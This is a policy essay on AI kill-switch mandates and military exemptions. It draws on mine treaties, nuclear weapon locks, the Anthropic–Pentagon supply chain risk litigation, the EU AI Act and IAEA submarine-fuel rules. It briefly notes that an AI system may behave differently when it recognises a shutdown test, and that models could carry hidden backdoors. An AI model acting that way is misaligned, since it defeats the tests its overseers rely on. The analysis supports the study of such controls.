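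A later treaty put numbers on the same idea. Amended Protocol II of 1996 belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which countries are now discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva. It covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance, as well as those that soldiers lay by hand outside marked and guarded areas. Its technical annex sets two limits:

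- no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days
- no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days

A backup mechanism makes the second limit possible. Each mine must need a part to explode that runs out irreversibly, such as a battery. If an army scatters 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may be left after 30 days, but no more than 10 may still work after 120 days. The backup therefore has to disable at least 99% of the mines that the self-destruct mechanism missed.

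The protocol is a better model for a shutdown mandate than a rule that only requires a kill switch, because an inspector can test compliance. A regulator could likewise require a developer to show how often a shutdown fails and how long it takes, and to provide a backup that works by a different method. The military again asked for time, and states could delay compliance with the protocol's limits for up to nine years.

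A failure rate means something different for software than for mines. Mines fail more or less separately, so a rate of one in 1,000 leaves a few live mines in a field. Copies of an AI model run the same code, so a fault in the shutdown procedure could affect all of them together. A rate of one in 1,000 might then mean that one shutdown in every 1,000 stops none of the copies, while the others work perfectly. Mines also do not react to being tested, while an AI system may behave differently if it recognises the test.

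### Locks on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise. Weapons designers call this "always/never". The two requirements conflict. A stronger lock helps prevent unauthorized use, but it adds a part that can break or a code that can go missing, which could stop the weapon from working when its use is ordered.

The United States addresses part of the problem with the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for nuclear weapons in NATO in June 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160. The United States had stationed many such weapons in allied countries, some with allied forces, and officials worried that a local commander, an ally or a thief might use one.

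A permissive action link prevents the soldiers who guard and would deliver a nuclear weapon from using it until higher authority releases the code. An army might use a similar lock to protect AI from its own members, and it can also require several keyholders. Armed forces accepted the permissive action link because the distant keyholder was their own commander-in-chief, which is evidence that they will not reject every lock controlled from far away.

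The lock is fail-safe: a weapon that receives no code stays locked. An enemy could therefore prevent a counter-attack by destroying the command system before it sent the codes. For decades the US Navy kept permissive action links off its submarine missiles because a submerged submarine may be out of contact when it has to fire. It relied instead on procedures that required several crew members to act together. Whether armed forces lock a given type of warhead can thus depend on how reliably they can communicate with the unit that carries it.

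An operating licence for AI chips resembles a permissive action link, the lock on a nuclear weapon, since both keep a machine from working without permission. But a nuclear weapon spends almost its whole life in storage, so the lock rarely interferes with its use. Military AI runs every day, so a failed licence renewal would interrupt it. The lock is also built deep into the nuclear weapon, so a thief takes both together and cannot remove the lock without ruining the weapon. A lock in an AI chip does not protect stolen weights in this way, because a thief can take the weights without the chip.

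### Destroying a missile after launch

A permissive action link cannot stop a missile that has left its silo. In a 1990 article in *Science & Global Security*, the physicist Sherman Frankel argued for a further safeguard, "postlaunch destruction". Missiles on test flights already carried equipment that let a safety officer blow them up if they went off course. Frankel proposed similar equipment for nuclear-armed missiles in service, so that a government could destroy one launched by accident or without authorisation. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, which leaves some time to act.

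The main objection was that an enemy might learn the codes, wait for a real launch, and destroy the missiles in flight. Installing a safeguard against accidents could therefore disarm a country, which might not discover the problem until it was at war.

Theft of the codes, especially by an insider, is a more serious danger than guessing. An enemy who transmitted a million guesses a second for 30 minutes would have about a one in ten billion chance of hitting a 64-bit code. Giving each missile its own code would limit the damage from a single theft. But a government that wants to be able to stop a mass launch has to keep all the codes where officials can reach them quickly, and a spy who got in could take them all.

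The United States did not adopt post-launch destruction for its nuclear force, and the risk of stolen codes was only part of the reason. Nuclear deterrence depends on what the enemy believes, so an enemy who merely thinks he has the codes may be more willing to attack. A military commander could raise the same objection to a kill switch in AI that defends against missiles or directs a fleet of drones.

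The objection that an enemy might steal the codes is weaker for most other military AI. Destroying a missile is final, while an operator can restart a planning assistant in minutes after a false shutdown. The keys to an AI system are also easier to change and test. An army can shut down its own model at a quiet time, check that the order works and then issue new keys, but nobody can rehearse recalling a nuclear missile under real conditions. An army that resists a kill switch because of the risk of theft should therefore have to show that a false shutdown would do damage before operators could restart the system.

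## When a supplier could switch off military AI: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Armed forces have accepted locks that their own commanders control, but a commercial supplier is outside the chain of command. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a security risk, partly because officials feared that the company could disable its AI during an operation. Anthropic said under oath that it could not. Two federal courts then reached opposite results under different laws. Their rulings are evidence of how the Pentagon might react if a law required its suppliers to keep a kill switch.

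### The contract and the two forbidden uses

In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic's Claude models for national-security work, through other companies' platforms. That July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into more of the department's work. Judge Rita Lin set out these facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026).

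Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At first the Pentagon did not see these limits as a security problem. While they were in force, it granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

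The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the amount of surveillance AI makes possible. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

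On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The act lets the government compel companies to supply it. Anthropic refused the terms.

### The designations of March 2026

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws:

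- **Section 3252 of Title 10** concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system.
- **Section 4713 of Title 41**, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

Anthropic challenged the first designation in California and the second in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), where it filed its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026).

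Meanwhile, the government was cutting off its own access to Claude. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed it by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to do the same. Nothing in Judge Lin's account suggests that Anthropic ever cut off a government user during the dispute.

### Could Anthropic have disabled Claude?

The Pentagon based the designation on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its chief technology officer. Michael wrote that Anthropic might "disable its technology", or change how Claude behaved during combat, if the company thought the military had crossed one of its red lines. He also warned that the model could contain backdoors or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He did not explain how the company would do any of this on a network it did not run.

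Anthropic answered with sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public-sector business. They described how a model reaches the Pentagon's systems:

1. Anthropic trains the model and delivers it to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors.
2. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test the model's security and its responses to realistic tasks. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.
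3. If the model passes, the Pentagon approves it for use.
4. The model then stays fixed. Anthropic cannot see what users ask it, change it or shut it down.
5. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which goes through the same tests and needs the same approval.

The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, but Claude Gov only records a risk score for each request, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The company therefore had no technical means of enforcing the two prohibitions in its contract. In an April court filing described in Axios' *Anthropic*, it said it had no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed a model.

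Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Pentagon controlled the deployed systems and had strong reason to contradict the company if it could. The Pentagon produced no contrary evidence and eventually stopped defending the claim.

Michael had a stronger complaint about the contract. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a red line. A commander cannot reasonably wait for a supplier to answer the phone during an operation. But Claude would have kept working if nobody had called, so the requirement he described was a contractual right to be asked rather than a switch.

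Anthropic could still limit what Claude does through training. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Training builds the tendency to refuse into the model before delivery, so Anthropic cannot trigger a refusal like this at a chosen moment. But it can still leave a user without help at a bad time, and no test can cover every possible request.

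### The California ruling

Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had misused Section 3252. She read the law as aimed at "covert acts or hacks", whereas Anthropic had argued openly over contract terms. She also rejected the idea that the company was a special danger because it could hide something in a future model, since many other technology suppliers could do the same. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

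The government's behaviour also undermined its case. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had considered using a law that would treat its products as essential. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael told the company by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

Judge Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond before the designation took effect. With that chance, Anthropic could have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about remote access. If officials had to give a company their technical evidence before ordering a shutdown, the company might be able to correct a similar mistake, provided there was time.

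Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that the ruling underestimates the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control" over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a much weaker reason to treat the supplier as a potential saboteur.

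### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, citing the danger of judges managing the supply of "vital AI technology" during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June.

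The kill switch was no longer central by the hearing on 19 May. Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside "the concern about the kill switch in real time" and asked about Claude's unpredictability instead. The government's lawyer said the main issue was trust and warned that Anthropic might add new red lines, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

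On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority decided that this did not matter, because Anthropic had enough influence to be a risk through training the model and being able, in theory, to supply updates. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" so that it would not perform work the Pentagon considered necessary, according to Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

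The majority also held that a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent. It read "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so the test depends on Anthropic's actions, not its motives, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
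| Must the supplier have hostile intent? | Yes, in effect | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because contract talks failed |
| Failure to give proper notice | Unlawful | Harmless |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The majority's point about updates is hard to reconcile with the evidence in California, where nobody disputed that the Pentagon tests and approves each new model. A supplier cannot interrupt an operation with an update that the customer can refuse. It has more influence through design, because it can train restrictions into the next model and the customer may not find them all. But so can every company that trains its own models, so the majority's reasoning could apply to Google or OpenAI as easily as to Anthropic.

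Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In the Clearinghouse's summary, she argues that Anthropic "did fall within" the law's definition of a supply chain risk. That argument would support the majority, so a "not" is probably missing from the summary. She had already criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

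Both rulings can stand because the two courts applied different laws. Mondaq explains that the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic's products from work under its own contracts, while the California injunction still blocks the broader designation. A defence contractor can therefore generally use Claude for business unrelated to those contracts.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the California ruling improve Anthropic's chances. Morse (2026, *The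 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The full court does not appear to have decided on the request by early December.

### How a shutdown mandate would collide with the Pentagon's position

Neither court considered a shutdown mandate, so what follows is an inference from the Pentagon's position and the D.C. Circuit's reading of the law. A mandate like the AI Kill Switch Act would require a developer to be able to stop its models. If the mandate covered copies on classified networks, Anthropic's arrangement with the Pentagon would not comply until the company added a way to stop those copies, which it now lacks.

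Adding a remote switch would create the danger that Michael described. The government abandoned his claim because the evidence showed that Anthropic lacked the ability to disable a deployed model. It never accepted that a supplier could safely have that ability. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on military AI suggests that the government considers it unsafe, since it requires contracts to prevent suppliers from disabling critical systems without federal approval.

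Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, the supplier's good intentions would not protect it. The law applies to "any person", and a company that can shut down a military model directly controls it. The Pentagon could therefore exclude a supplier for having a switch that another law required it to install. The supplier would have to break that law or risk losing its military business.

One weakness in this inference is that the Pentagon buys AI from other companies that train and update their own models, so it does not object to every kind of supplier control. It was alarmed by control in the hands of a company it had stopped trusting, and it might accept a switch held by a supplier it trusts. But a mandate has to work for years, and trust can disappear much sooner. Anthropic went from winning a major contract to being designated a supply chain risk in about eight months.

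Congress could also remove the legal conflict by specifying in a mandate that a supplier does not become a supply chain risk merely by maintaining a shutdown capability that the law requires. The Pentagon would still not have to buy the product. Officials who thought the switch was dangerous could choose a supplier without one, if the mandate left any on the market.

The D.C. Circuit could also change its position. If it held that Section 4713 requires hostile intent, it would be hard to call a company a saboteur for openly installing a switch to comply with the law. The Pentagon would still have a military objection, because an enemy might take control of the switch whatever the supplier intended.

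### Would a different switch holder satisfy the Pentagon?

The Pentagon has several fears, and changing who holds the switch would address only some of them. Hegseth's main complaint was that "unelected tech executives" would have power over military operations. A law could meet much of this complaint by letting the developer keep the switch but requiring government approval to use it on military systems. The strongest version would also build this rule into the switch, which would need digital signatures from both the developer and an authorised official.

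This would also fit the June memorandum. But nobody could stop a dangerous model quickly if the official was unreachable or refused to sign. That is a serious drawback if the military itself is misusing the model or has not noticed that it is out of control.

Another option is to give the switch to a civilian department. This removes the supplier's veto but creates another within the government. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security does not have to consult the Pentagon before ordering a shutdown. Losing a planning system during a battle would probably still trouble a commander, even if another department ordered the shutdown. The President could settle a dispute between the departments, but perhaps not in time to prevent harm. A civilian order can also affect much more than its stated target, as the Commerce Department's June 2026 order did.

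The Pentagon would have the least reason to object to a switch that the military itself held. But the developer would still have trained the model and might also have written the switch's software. An official who believes the developer might hide a backdoor in the model has little reason to trust the developer to build the switch properly. Independent testing addresses that fear better than giving the military control of the switch.

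A government switch would therefore address the charge that a company can veto military decisions, provided commanders have a say in when the switch is used. It would not address the D.C. Circuit's concern about training. If the Pentagon took that concern to its logical conclusion, it could trust only models it had trained itself or tested far more thoroughly than it does now.

### What allies fear about the F-35

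Allies that buy the F-35 fighter aircraft from the United States have a similar worry. In March 2025, after Washington paused military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing some intelligence with it, European politicians and commentators asked whether the United States could remotely disable their countries' F-35s. The Pentagon's F-35 office denied that a kill switch existed, and Belgium's chief of defence said that the F-35 was not remote-controlled. No public evidence shows that either was wrong.

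In this case, the United States is the supplier that denies having a switch, and its allies are the customers who have to decide whether to believe it. Even if no switch exists, the allies depend on the United States for the F-35's software updates, spare parts and regularly updated data that help it recognise enemy radars. An ally that lost this support could keep flying for a while, but its aircraft would become less effective and more of them would be grounded.

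| Source of control | F-35 sold to an ally | Claude on a classified network | How soon a cut-off matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote switch | No public evidence of one | None, on undisputed evidence | At once |
| Updates | The US controls the main software and much of the threat data | Anthropic supplies new models, but the Pentagon must approve them | Weeks to years |
| Parts and support | Many spare parts come from a shared pool that the US manages | The model does not wear out, though users may need technical help | Months to years |

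Iran's F-14 fighters show how slowly the loss of support can take effect. The United States stopped supplying parts after the 1979 revolution, but Iran kept some of the aircraft flying for decades by smuggling parts and stripping other planes. Withholding parts limited how many aircraft Iran could fly but could not ground them all at once, as a remote switch would have done in 1979.

Claude Gov is less dependent on its supplier than an F-35 in one respect, because an approved copy of the model can keep running without new parts. Without updates from Anthropic, it may soon fall behind newer models, but it will not stop in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon also has remedies against Anthropic that a foreign buyer of the F-35, such as a small European country, lacks against Washington. It can test Anthropic's models before accepting them, take the company to an American court, or try to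 compel supply under the Defense Production Act.

The Pentagon now depends on its AI supplier only in ways that would affect it slowly, such as needing updates and new models. A shutdown mandate would add a remote switch that takes effect in minutes. An army can prepare for the loss of updates by keeping older versions and finding a second supplier, but it has far less time to respond to a shutdown. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably reject a supplier's switch while still relying on that supplier for new models. But banning the switch would not make the Pentagon independent, since the supplier would still decide what to build next and could refuse to sell it.

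## Writing a military exemption and finding its boundary

A legislature could exempt military AI from a shutdown mandate to avoid a clash with the Pentagon, which fears kill switches held by suppliers. It would then have to define military AI, which is hard when an army and a supermarket can use the same model. Depending on the wording, the exemption might cover a single copy of a model on a guarded network or every product of a company with a defence contract.

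### Five ways to define what is exempt

An exemption can depend on who uses a system, what they use it for, who supplies it, which network it runs on, or whether an official has granted a waiver.

- **User:** The law exempts any system that the armed forces or an intelligence agency operates. This is easy to check, but it also exempts the army's payroll software, and it leaves unclear whether a contractor working for the army counts as part of it.
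- **Purpose:** The law exempts military and national-security work, whoever does it. This covers contractors and can leave out payroll, but people can use a general-purpose model for a military task in one request and a civilian task in the next.
- **Supplier:** The law exempts certain companies, such as those that sell only to the armed forces. A company could qualify by moving its defence work into a subsidiary. A mandate that binds only large commercial companies creates this kind of exemption without mentioning the military.
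- **Network:** The law exempts copies that run on a network approved for classified information. The government already knows which networks these are. But the test leaves out GenAI.mil, which handles unclassified data, and it gives officials a reason to move ordinary software onto classified networks.
- **Waiver:** Nothing is exempt until an official decides that it should be. This can be the most precise form, but it is slow, and an official who grants every request turns it into a blanket exemption. The Pentagon can already waive its review of autonomous weapons in urgent cases, and the AI Guardrails Act, another bill in Congress, also provides for a waiver.

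A drafter can combine these tests. Requiring both a military purpose and a classified network makes an exemption narrower than either test alone would, and accepting either one makes it wider.

### Reasons for exempting military AI

Secrecy is one reason for an exemption, because a mandate produces information about the systems it covers. The AI Kill Switch Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require companies to report incidents and let officials inspect their premises to verify a shutdown. The bill protects what companies submit from freedom-of-information requests but has no procedure for classified material. A report on a classified system could therefore reveal to officials without clearance which agency uses a model and for what. Cheverton (2025) raises a similar worry in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, which warns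 that even if a register of AI models left out military tools, an enemy with access to it might learn about the commercial models those tools are built on.

Armed forces also have to keep their systems ready for use. Each shutdown drill takes a system out of service, and a false alarm could shut one down during a battle. Adding a kill switch to software the military has already approved may mean testing and approving it again.

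An enemy could attack the switch itself, and a public mandate would make this somewhat easier. The AI Kill Switch Act requires CISA to post its shutdown standards on a public website. If military copies followed those standards, an enemy would know that each copy had a switch and roughly how it worked. The danger is modest if the switch is well designed, because its security should depend on secret keys, not a secret design.

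Finally, a national mandate does not bind rival armed forces. If a switch makes an army less effective, a country that requires one puts itself at a disadvantage. The Hague mine convention applied only if every country in the war had joined it, which reflects the same worry. But a control can be worth having even if the enemy lacks it, as with the American locks on nuclear weapons in NATO countries.

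Each of these reasons supports a different exemption. Secrecy is a reason to exempt military systems from ordinary reporting and inspection, or to use inspectors with clearances. The risk of enemy attack is a reason to reject a switch reachable from outside the network. Readiness is a reason to let commanders choose when to hold drills. None of the three shows that a planning assistant's own commander should be unable to stop it. Competition with rivals could justify a complete exemption, but only for systems where any stop control would do more harm than good.

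The European Union gives different reasons for exempting military AI from its AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, the EU's founding treaties make national security the sole responsibility of member states, and public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for military AI. The recital also mentions the "operational needs" of national security but does not explain what they are.

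The first of these reasons concerns legislative power, and it does not apply in the United States, where the Constitution lets Congress make rules for the armed forces. The second is a weak reason to exempt military systems from shutdown rules, because the law of war limits whom an army may attack but has no detailed rules on how to stop a planning assistant or a cyber-defence agent.

### What "exclusively" means in the EU AI Act

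The EU exemption depends on purpose. Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone sells, deploys or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies to private companies as well as government bodies.

Read alone, "exclusively" might seem to bring any system with a civilian customer fully under the AI Act. Recital 24 gives a more complicated answer:

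- If a company sells a system for both military and civilian purposes, the system falls under the Act and the company must make it comply. Armed forces can still use it for military work, and the Act does not govern that use.
- If a company sells a system for civilian purposes and an army then uses it for military ones, the Act does not apply to the army's use, whether or not anyone has modified the system.
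- If someone uses a military system for a civilian purpose, even temporarily, the Act applies. Whoever uses it that way must make sure that it complies.

The word "exclusively" therefore seems to apply to each sale or use, not to everything a model has ever done. The phrase "in so far" supports this reading because it allows the same product to be partly inside the AI Act and partly outside. Recitals guide courts but cannot override the articles, so a court could still read "exclusively" more strictly.

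ECNL (2022), a group that works on the law affecting civil society, quotes an earlier draft from the Slovenian presidency of the EU Council that referred to a system "developed exclusively for military purposes". That test depends on a system's origin, which a company can establish once and record. But it would not exempt a commercial chatbot that an army had bought. The final text does exempt the army's use of it, though that status can change whenever someone uses the system for something else.

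The European Commission's summary, *Scope and objectives*, blurs this difference by describing the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national-security purposes. A supplier who relied on the summary instead of the article, which is the binding text, might wrongly conclude that the AI Act governs an army's use of a civilian product.

The boundary of "national security" is also uncertain. Recital 24 keeps law enforcement and public security inside the AI Act, but an intelligence service and a police force may use the same software to look for the same terrorist. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that this distinction is difficult in practice and that the exclusion does not fit easily with the case law of the EU's highest court. That court has applied EU law to private companies that a state ordered to handle data for its security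 services, whereas Article 2(3) exempts national-security work regardless of who does it.

### How little of a kill switch the exclusion removes

The stop function that this exclusion removes is quite limited. The stop button in the European Commission's *Article 14* is for the people who oversee a high-risk system, who normally work for the organisation that uses it. The article does not require a remote switch for the supplier or the regulator, so it would not have given Anthropic a way to interrupt a military operation.

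An army could therefore comply with Article 14 without creating the danger that the Pentagon fears most, because the army itself would control the stop button. The Pentagon already requires similar deactivation procedures for autonomous weapons. The case for exempting armed forces from Article 14 is much weaker than the case for exempting them from a mandate that gives an outsider control.

Article 14 would not apply to many military systems even without the exclusion. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers fields such as recruitment, education and border control, but has no category for weapons or military planning. Software that ranks applicants to join the army is a harder case because recruitment is on the list. A court would have to decide whether hiring soldiers is a military purpose or ordinary staff administration.

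The stop requirement has also not taken effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for some high-risk systems to December 2027 and for others to August 2028.

An exempt army may still get a stop button, because a company that sells one product to both hospitals and armies has to build the function for the hospitals and may find it cheaper to leave it in the military version. Cheverton argues more generally that the boundaries of such exemptions can "at best, be porous", since rules on general-purpose models affect the tools available to exempt military users. She sees this mainly as a disadvantage for defence, and her paper was sponsored by PrimerAI, which sells AI to defence and intelligence customers. But she also recommends that armed forces adopt civilian safety tools and align with civilian standards where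 they can, to save money and make systems work together. A stop function that a commander controls could be one of those tools.

### The Council of Europe's two clauses

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with more members than the EU, has a separate convention on AI. *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024) does not require a kill switch, but its scope clauses show that a drafter can treat security differently from defence.

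Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national-security interests, although it may choose to. These activities must still respect the state's democratic institutions and international law, including human rights.

Article 3(4) is much shorter: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." It has no conditions and gives states no option to bring defence back in. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), the drafters took the wording from the organisation's founding statute, which leaves defence outside its work. The clause reflects a limit on the organisation's powers more than a judgement about military AI. A national parliament without such a limit would have little reason to copy it.

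| | EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Convention, Article 3(2) | Convention, Article 3(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is exempt | Sale or use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes | Activities that protect national-security interests | "Matters relating to national defence" |
| Conditions | None beyond the purpose | Respect for international law and democratic institutions | None |
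| System with both uses | A system sold for both must comply, but its military use is exempt | Civilian uses stay covered | The text is silent |

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the national-security clause as a "blanket exemption" and warns that unclear limits make the law less predictable. The explanatory report partly answers this by limiting the exemption to activities that relate to national security and keeping dual-use systems covered when people intend to use them for other purposes. But the report says it is not an authoritative interpretation, and governments would be the first to judge their own security interests. "Blanket exemption" better describes the defence clause, where even the word "matters" has no obvious limit.

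Neither clause has been tried in practice. According to the Council of Europe, the convention had 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that it was still not in force in September.

### Unwritten exemptions in the AI Kill Switch Act

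The AI Kill Switch Act has no clause that exempts military or intelligence systems. When the Secretary of Homeland Security updates the bill's definitions, one factor is the "need to cover" companies whose work could advance AI capabilities in national security, which is a reason to include defence suppliers. But the Secretary may also consider any other factor that seems relevant, so a later update might leave them out and create a military exemption by regulation, without a vote in Congress.

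As written, the Act would already leave out much military AI. It almost certainly does not bind the Pentagon as a user. A covered entity must offer its technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, and a department that runs AI for its own staff does neither, even if it trained the model itself. A small company that sells only to the armed forces would also fall below the revenue threshold.

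The Act is less clear about military versions of commercial models. If Claude Gov or ChatGPT Mil counts as the same technology as the public product, the developer's commercial revenue easily brings it under the Act. If it counts as a separate technology, the Act covers it only if its own revenue reaches $500 million in a year. The Pentagon contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI have ceilings of $200 million each, so none would be enough alone. Under that reading, a developer could reduce its duties by renaming its military model and changing it enough to make the distinction credible.

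The text also leaves unclear whether a company must be able to stop a copy that the Pentagon runs on a classified network. It requires a company to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could mean any technology the company developed, wherever it runs, or only the copies it operates. On the first reading, Anthropic would have to add a remote switch, which it told a court it does not have. On the second, the Act would not cover the classified copy. The first reading fits the Act's purpose better, because a dangerous model is no safer on somebody else's server. The second fits better with the rest of the Act, which is mostly written as if a company can carry out a shutdown itself.

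The exemption for non-commercial use might also cover some military suppliers. It applies to an entity that operates or supplies a covered technology for "personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization only". An army does not use AI to make a profit, so a supplier with only military customers might argue that their use is non-commercial. The government could reply that selling software for hundreds of millions of dollars is plainly commerce. The word "utilization" suggests that the customer's use is what matters, which favors the supplier, but the outcome is uncertain.

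The clause also refers to "a" covered technology, not all of a company's technologies. Read literally, it would exempt a whole company that supplied one large model to universities for research, even if the company sold another to the public. A court would probably reject this reading because it would let any large developer easily escape the mandate. Adding "with respect to that technology" would remove the doubt.

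An unwritten exemption can also leave officials with a duty they cannot enforce. The Act counts interference with a lawful shutdown instruction as an incident and does not require the interference to come from the AI system, so an officer who stopped a supplier from shutting down a military copy could cause a covered incident. But the Secretary can order or fine only the covered company, which in this case would be trying to obey. To avoid this, Congress would have to specify whether the mandate covers copies the government runs and, if it does, who must shut them down.

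### How nuclear inspectors handle submarine fuel

Drafters of nuclear safeguards faced a similar problem, because nuclear material can fuel power stations and submarines or be used in bombs. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that they are not making any. The treaty does not forbid nuclear-powered submarines, but a navy will not let inspectors examine a submarine's reactor whenever they like.

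Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model agreement for these inspections, allows a country to withdraw nuclear material from them for a military use that the treaty permits. The exemption works as follows:

1. The country tells the IAEA about the activity. It confirms that the material will not go into a nuclear weapon and that the use will not break any promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes.
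2. The country and the IAEA agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which inspections will not apply.
3. The country keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material.
4. Inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA has to agree to the arrangement, but it does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it. This answers much of the secrecy argument, because an outside body can know how much material is exempt and when the exemption ends without learning how a submarine works.

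InDepthNews explains that once the fuel is inside a submarine, inspectors can no longer carry out routine checks and lose their continuous record of where it is. A country could use that gap in monitoring to divert material to a weapon.

Australia is now seeking to use the provision, which Rauf (2026) calls a loophole. Rauf reports that in September 2021 Australia told the IAEA that it planned to acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines with British and American help, and that it would seek to exempt the reactors and their highly enriched uranium. A 2024 treaty between the three countries (UK Government, 2024) records Australia's intention to negotiate an arrangement under Article 14 of its safeguards agreement, which corresponds to paragraph 14 of the model.

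The partners have added safeguards of their own. Australia's embassy and UN mission in Vienna says that Australia will receive the fuel in complete, welded power units and will not enrich or reprocess uranium for the submarines. The fuel could not be used in a weapon without chemical processing in facilities that Australia does not have. Britain and the United States can transfer nuclear material to Australia only after Australia has an arrangement with the IAEA.

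China disputes the plan. It organised a workshop in Vienna in April 2025, and the IAEA's *Chair's Summary* (2025) calls for governments to discuss any use of Article 14, which it describes as sensitive and complex. The UK Government's *Australia's naval nuclear propulsion* (2025) reported in June 2025 that Australia's talks with the IAEA were continuing, after almost four years. Anyone relying on the precedent should check whether the talks have since produced an agreement.

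Like an exemption for submarine fuel, an exemption for military AI could have a declared purpose, a record and an end. A regulator might know how many exempt copies of a model exist and which agency holds them, without seeing how the agency uses them. But unlike uranium, a model can be copied. A developer can give an army one copy and keep selling the original, so the exemption has to apply to a particular copy and not to the model as a whole. Copying weights is also far easier than opening a welded reactor, so an inventory of copies is harder to verify than a quantity of fuel.

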